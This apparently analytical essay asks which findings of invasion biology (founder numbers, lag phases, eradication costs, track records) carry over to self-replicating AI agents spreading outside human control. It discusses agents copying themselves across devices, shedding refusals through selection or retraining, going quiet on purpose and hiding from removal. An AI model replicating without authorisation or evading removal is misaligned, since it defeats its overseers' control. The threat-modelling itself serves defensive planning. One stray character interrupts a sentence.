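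An exact copy of a model keeps its training but may behave differently in a new setting. *The New Is Old*, a study of rice that has gone wild and become a weed, describes how life outside cultivation can activate silent genes and bring out traits that were hidden in the crop. This took generations of selection in the rice, whereas a language model may behave in a way its developers never saw as soon as it receives a new prompt, without any change to its weights.

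A population can also lose its docility even if no individual model does. Palisade's larger Qwen agents refused in 78 percent of their third-hop runs. If a model that never refuses leaves two offspring per copy, an otherwise identical model that refuses 78 percent of the time would leave 0.44 on average, and its line would die out. A feral population would soon consist of models that never refused to begin with, even if such models were rare among those people had bred.

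People can speed this up, since anyone with the skill and modest computing power can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less. A capable agent might eventually do the same to its own copies. Boudry and Friederich point out that if the agent chose the changes with a purpose in mind, it would be acting as a breeder, so the selection would not be blind. The copies would still be outside human control, and their traits would depend on the agent's goals.

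## Which findings about biological invasions carry over

Some findings of invasion biology are poorly supported even for organisms. *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018) reviews about 1,100 studies that test 12 well-known hypotheses about invasions. The evidence supported six of the hypotheses, went against three and was mixed on the rest. Most of it came from land habitats, and more came from plants than from animals. Even a reliable finding carries over to AI agents only if whatever causes the pattern in organisms is also present in the agents.

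### Do most introductions fail?

In 1996 the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", which holds that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. By this rule, about 1 percent of introduced species become pests. Williamson and Fitter worked mainly from British records and counted anything between 5 and 20 percent as about one in ten.

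Later evidence mostly contradicts these figures. Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, who reviewed the rule for Jeschke and Heger's book, suggest replacing 10 percent with 50 percent for vertebrates and 25 percent for other organisms. If those rates apply at both steps, a quarter of introduced vertebrates and about 6 percent of other introduced species become pests. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) compiled a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, and found that the share of established plants that do harm varies widely around the world.

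The higher rates may partly reflect incomplete records. Daniel Simberloff and colleagues point out that many failed introductions go unreported. Suppose people introduce 100 species and ten establish themselves. If the records include all ten successes but only 30 of the 90 failures, the success rate appears to be 25 percent. If they include only ten failures, it appears to be 50 percent.

Organisms fail because the climate is wrong, too few arrive, something eats them or they are unlucky. AI agents can fail for similar reasons, such as landing on unsuitable machines, botching the installation, refusing the task or getting shut down. But how often they fail depends on the reproduction number. If that number is below 1, every line eventually dies out, but in the earlier example with six attempts per copy, only about one founder's line in eight does. A 90 percent failure rate is therefore no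 more likely for AI agents than many other rates.

Failures would also be less independent than among plant species introduced to a new country, where some may do well while others die because their needs differ. Releases of one AI model share the same abilities and meet much the same software everywhere, so nearly all of them may fail or nearly all may succeed. An average success rate over several models would predict neither outcome well.

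People can also correct a failed release and try again, as somebody did with the first version of Code Red. A long run of failures is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a plant that keeps arriving unchanged. The recording problem does carry over, because an agent that stops after two hops may go unreported, while one that spreads to thousands of machines will probably make the news.

### More founders, more chances

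Propagule pressure is the best supported of the 12 hypotheses, with about 80 percent of 92 studies in its favour. *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* (Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn, 2005) proposed it as a key to why some introduced populations establish themselves and others don't. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found a positive effect in every subset examined. The effect was not clearly larger in New Zealand than elsewhere, although critics had suspected that it came mainly from birds released there, where settlers kept unusually good records.

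In eleven of the studies, experimenters founded populations of different sizes and counted how many survived. Increasing the number of founders tenfold multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 18.5. For example, if ten founders have a 20 percent chance of establishment, a hundred have about a 74 percent chance. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100.

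More founders could produce an effect this large simply by adding more chances of success. If ten founders together have a 1 percent chance of success, and founders succeed or fail independently, a hundred have a 9.6 percent chance, which multiplies the odds by 10.5. The odds grow by a larger factor when the initial chance is higher. The effect therefore doesn't require mates or varied genes, and it should apply to AI agents too.

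For AI agents, however, the number of founders may matter most at a different point. This table assumes that each copy makes six independent attempts to set up another copy, then stops, and never runs short of targets.

| Success rate per attempt | Average offspring per copy | Chance that 1 founder's line lasts | 2 founders | 10 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.0 | 87% | 98% | nearly 100% |
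| 25% | 1.5 | 66% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 17.5% | 1.05 | 11% | 21% | 69% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cassey and colleagues advise managers to reduce releases to single figures, or ideally to zero. A single-figure limit would be far too high for an agent whose copies each produce two more on average, because one copy would usually be enough to start a lasting population. If each copy produces only 0.9 more on average, the population will die out however many founders it has, unless copies help each other as in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

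A population that can't sustain itself can still persist if people keep adding to it. If each copy produces 0.9 offspring on average, each launch leads to an average of ten copies, including the first, before the line dies out. If somebody launches a copy every day, some may always be running, and an investigator could easily mistake them for an established population. They would disappear some time after the launches stopped, so investigators would need to find out which copies people had started.

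### Where propagule pressure divides

*Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* (Simberloff, 2009) distinguishes several reasons why more arrivals help an introduced population establish itself. A few chance deaths are less likely to wipe out a large group. Releases at different times are less likely to all meet a drought or a hard winter. Continued arrivals bring new genes to a population that started with little genetic variation.

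Chance losses threaten small groups of AI copies as much as small groups of animals. Conditions also vary for AI agents. A flaw that gives them access one week may be gone the next, or a company may be unusually alert after another attack. Repeated releases should therefore help AI agents for the same reasons that repeated releases help animals.

The genetic benefit of introducing more individuals does not carry over to exact copies, because a thousand copies of one set of weights contain no more variety than one. Plants offer a partial test, because many invasive plants can reproduce without a mate. Cassey and colleagues found a weaker effect of propagule pressure in plants than in animals, and suggest this ability as a possible reason. Only 10 of the 96 relationships they analysed concerned plants, so the difference could have another cause.

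People could still add variety by releasing different models. Suppose each model has a 30 percent chance of being unable to spread at all, perhaps because it refuses the task or depends on a flaw that everyone has fixed. A thousand copies of one model still have at least a 30 percent chance of all failing. If three models have independent weaknesses, the chance that none of them can spread is 2.7 percent, though models trained on similar data by similar methods probably share some weaknesses. Ecologists call the number of species that people introduce "colonisation pressure". The AI counterpart is the number of different models released, which may matter more than the number of copies.

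### Why invaders seem to wait

The longest well-known lag phases come from trees. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik compared when foreign trees and shrubs were first planted in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin, with when they began to spread. The delay averaged 147 years overall, 131 for shrubs and 170 for trees. These averages leave out the many planted species that have never spread, so a gardener can't use them to predict whether a species that hasn't spread yet will become invasive.

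The biologists Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé attributed some lags between a species' arrival and its rapid spread to ordinary population growth, some to environmental change and some to genetic adaptation. Each of these causes would affect AI agents differently.

Part of the lag in a biological invasion comes from growth alone, because an increase from ten individuals to twenty attracts no attention. This part carries over to AI agents, but it shrinks from years to hours or weeks. Suppose nobody notices a population of agents until it reaches 10,000 copies. Starting from one, it has to double about 13 times. That takes 42 hours if it doubles every 3.15 hours, as in the earlier example based on Palisade's success rates, and 40 days if it doubles every three days on television boxes.

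Late detection makes the quiet period look shorter than it was, because records begin only when someone finds the species. *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* cites the Mediterranean fruit fly, which may have lived in California for more than 50 years before its discovery in 1975, though other entomologists dispute this. Copies of an AI agent on neglected devices could also go unrecorded for a long time.

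Some introduced species cannot spread until another species arrives. Several kinds of ornamental fig grew in Miami for decades without producing seedlings, because each needs its own species of wasp to pollinate it. Once the wasps arrived, the figs began to spread. A harness for self-replicating agents could similarly sit unused until somebody released a model capable enough to run it on cheap hardware. How long that took would depend on AI developers, and could not be predicted by examining the harness.

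Slow genetic adaptation is the cause that changes most. An insect population may need many generations before a useful variant becomes common. An agent can try another approach within minutes and pass on notes about what worked, so it may not need to wait for selection. But notes may not be enough when the model itself is the limitation. They helped Anthropic's small Qwen agents, but no small model passed the company's full replication test. Agents limited by their model might make no progress for months and then spread quickly after adopting a better one.

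Unlike a plant, an agent could also wait on purpose. In most lag phases the population is small, so it is easy to remove if anyone finds it. But a population of agents could spread to thousands of machines and then go quiet. Defenders who took the quiet as a sign of small numbers would underestimate how hard the agents would be to remove.

### Why size makes eradication harder

In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations by 18 kinds of weed that Californian officials had tried to eradicate. The officials counted an attempt as successful after finding none of the weed for three years in a row.

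| Area over which the weed had spread | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work in successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 | 63 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 7 | 3 | 180 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 14 | 5 | 1,496 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 | 1,845 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 | none successful |

At the chapter's estimate of $96 an hour, a successful project cost about $6,000 in the smallest category and $177,000 in the second largest. Work on the four largest infestations had already taken an average of 42,751 hours each, or about $4 million, and was continuing. Even the three successes above 100 hectares each required treating less than a hectare, because the plants were thinly scattered. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* covers 111 programmes. Four had succeeded, all against infestations smaller than a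 hectare.

Insects show a weaker effect of area. Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, collected 672 programmes against insects and their relatives from 91 countries. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 had succeeded, though agencies may have been slower to publicise their failures. Each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by only about 1.3. Costs rose more steeply, roughly as

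*C* = 0.56 × *A*^0.416

where *C* is the cost in millions of 2005 dollars and *A* is the area in square kilometres. A programme covering 1 square kilometre would cost about $560,000, and one covering 100 square kilometres about $3.8 million.

How easily people could detect the insect mattered far more than area. The odds of success were about eight times higher for easily detected species, such as those with a trap baited with their own scent. On these figures, area would have to increase a hundred-millionfold to reduce the odds by the same factor. Insects with good traps also tend to have good methods of control, so detection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent's ability to hide could matter more than the number of its copies.

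Invasions that cover a larger area are harder to eradicate because people have to find and treat every patch, often on land with many owners. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) summarises a study of 136 campaigns in which local ones succeeded more often than regional or national ones. For AI agents, the number of people who have to act is a better measure of difficulty than physical distance. The finding carries over to ten thousand copies on the television boxes of ten thousand households, which require ten thousand clean-ups unless internet providers can act for their customers. It mostly fails if the same copies all rely on one company's model, because the company can block them together once it recognises them.

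Better methods can also make large eradications possible. According to Veitch and Clout, conservationists in New Zealand were removing brown rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares by 2002, more than a thousand times larger than the first islands they had cleared about 40 years earlier. Something similar happened with Emotet, malware controlled through central servers. Police in several countries seized the servers in January 2021, and that April an update from the authorities removed Emotet from infected machines around the world, but it was back by November. Preventing reinvasion is one of Veitch and Clout's standard conditions for eradication, and it is hard to do when anyone can relaunch an open-weight model.

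Another of their conditions is to remove individuals faster than they reproduce. A weed that spreads from 0.1 to 1,000 hectares has expanded ten thousandfold, which usually takes years, so officials have time to find it while it is small. A population of AI copies could grow by the same factor in 42 hours or 40 days, the two times calculated for the lag phase. It would still be cheap to eradicate at first, but weekly inspections would miss that period if the growth took 42 hours.

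The usual test for eradication does not carry over. Tobin and colleagues counted an insect as eradicated if suitable surveys had found none for two or three times its normal generation time. In Palisade's chain, three generations took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A dormant copy can last far longer than that, so the waiting period would have to depend on how long a device might stay switched off.

### A track record that does not exist yet

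Biologists have had little success predicting invaders from their traits. They have proposed both short and long lifespans, and both small and large bodies, as advantages. Whether a species has already invaded somewhere else is a better guide. Since 1997, Australia has screened proposed plant imports with a questionnaire that includes several questions about whether the plant is a weed in other countries.

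A track record is useful because it reflects every cause, including those nobody has identified. A plant that has overrun three countries evidently has what it needs to spread, even if botanists don't know what that is. If the plant hasn't changed much and conditions in a fourth country are similar, its record helps predict whether it will spread there too.

This method cannot be applied to AI agents, because nobody knows of an AI population that has established itself in the wild. News reports from the second half of 2026 do not change this. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes experiments in which Xudong Pan of Fudan University found that models, after a little prompting, would break into remote computers and copy themselves to gain resources. In October, Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that small models might be months away from spreading across household gadgets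 on their own. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also writes that such spread has not happened yet, though he治 treats it as a less novel threat than it seems.

The absence of known cases is hard to interpret because nobody has counted how many people have launched self-replicating agents outside a laboratory. If *n* independent releases have all failed, statisticians can rule out a success rate above roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Three hundred failures would put the limit at 1 percent, but three would rule out almost nothing. Older releases also used weaker models, and an established population could have gone unnoticed.

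When a plant has no invasion record of its own, biologists may look at its close relatives. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are computer worms. Conficker's long survival is good evidence that neglected machines can host unwanted software for years, and an AI agent would find the same neglect. The worm's history is much weaker evidence of how an agent would spread, because Conficker could not plan. Laboratory runs test the right kind of agent, but in an artificial setting.

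If an AI population did establish itself, its record would be an unusually good guide to how the same agent would do elsewhere. Another copy with the same weights, harness and instructions would have the same abilities, and much of the world's hardware runs the same software. But the record would lose its value quickly. Biologists can still learn something about a plant from an invasion a century ago, while an AI agent's record might be out of date within a year. Defenders would respond to the first outbreak, so the second would meet different conditions, and within months people might be releasing agents built on stronger models.

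### Spread, harm and extinction

A species can spread widely without wiping out its competitors. More than 2,000 introduced plant species grow wild in New Zealand, about as many as the native ones, yet botanists know of only a handful of native plants that have died out there. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, describes outcomes ranging from benefits for native species to devastating impacts.

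Competitors often survive because they don't need exactly the same things as the invader, or because some places suit them better. In the standard model of two competing species, both can persist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Competition can also take a long time to drive a species extinct, so some native plants that survive today may still disappear.

Introduced predators and diseases are more dangerous than competitors. Veitch and Clout note that biologists attribute many extinctions of birds, reptiles and plants to introduced mammals, and they think invasive species are probably already the main cause of extinctions on islands. In Guam, the brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds. In Britain, the grey squirrel competes with the native red squirrel, but it also carries a virus that kills red squirrels. Red squirrels decline 17 to 25 times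 faster where the virus is present.

AI agents and people have very different needs. Copies on household devices would compete with people for processing time, network capacity and a little electricity, but not for food or living space. This competition could be expensive and annoying, but it gives no reason to expect people to die out because copies became common.

This reassurance applies only to harm from competition for resources. An agent could also attack a hospital or steal from a bank, which would make it more like the squirrels' virus than a rival for acorns. Its danger would then depend on its abilities and instructions, so a small population could do more harm than a large one. The reassurance also doesn't apply to Hendrycks's concern that people will gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, because that could happen without any unauthorised copying.

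Copies of an agent would compete more directly with other software, because a television box with 4 gigabytes of memory has room for very little. In 2003 the Welchia worm spread through the same Windows flaw as an earlier worm, Blaster, and was programmed to delete Blaster from the machines it reached. Blaster survived because Welchia did not reach every infected machine. An agent that planned might search for a rival more thoroughly than any animal could, but to eliminate the rival it would still have to find every copy, which is as hard for an agent as for a human defender.

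### The findings compared

This table also includes the findings on Allee effects and resistance discussed in earlier sections.

| Finding | Cause in organisms | State of that cause in AI agents | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most introductions fail | Unsuitable habitat, small numbers, bad luck | Present, but releases of one model tend to fail or succeed together | Holds in altered form; the percentages fail |
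| More founders and repeated releases succeed more often | More chances to escape bad luck and bad conditions | Present | Holds, though one or two founders may be enough |
| Larger founding groups avoid genetic problems | More varied genes and less inbreeding | Absent among exact copies | Fails; the number of different models matters instead |
| Spread follows a long lag phase | Slow early growth, late detection, missing partners, slow adaptation | Growth and adaptation are faster; agents can also wait deliberately | Holds in altered form; usually much shorter |
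| Eradication becomes harder as the infested area grows | People have to find and treat every patch | Present on seized devices; mostly absent where one company can stop every copy | Holds in altered form; the number of people who must act replaces area |
| Past invasion predicts invasion | Lasting traits and similar habitats | Present for unchanged agents, but there is no known invasion to learn from | Fails for now |
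| Wide spread seldom by itself drives competitors extinct | Competitors have different needs or keep places that suit them | Present between agents and people | Holds in altered form; gives no protection against deliberate harm |
| Small populations die out below a threshold (Allee effect) | Mainly failure to find mates in the spongy moth | Absent, but pooled work could create a threshold | Fails for copies that work alone; may hold in altered form for groups |
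| Incomplete control breeds resistance | Survivors pass on differences that helped them survive | Absent if all copies are identical; present if weights, notes or instructions differ | Holds in altered form; agents may also adapt by planning |
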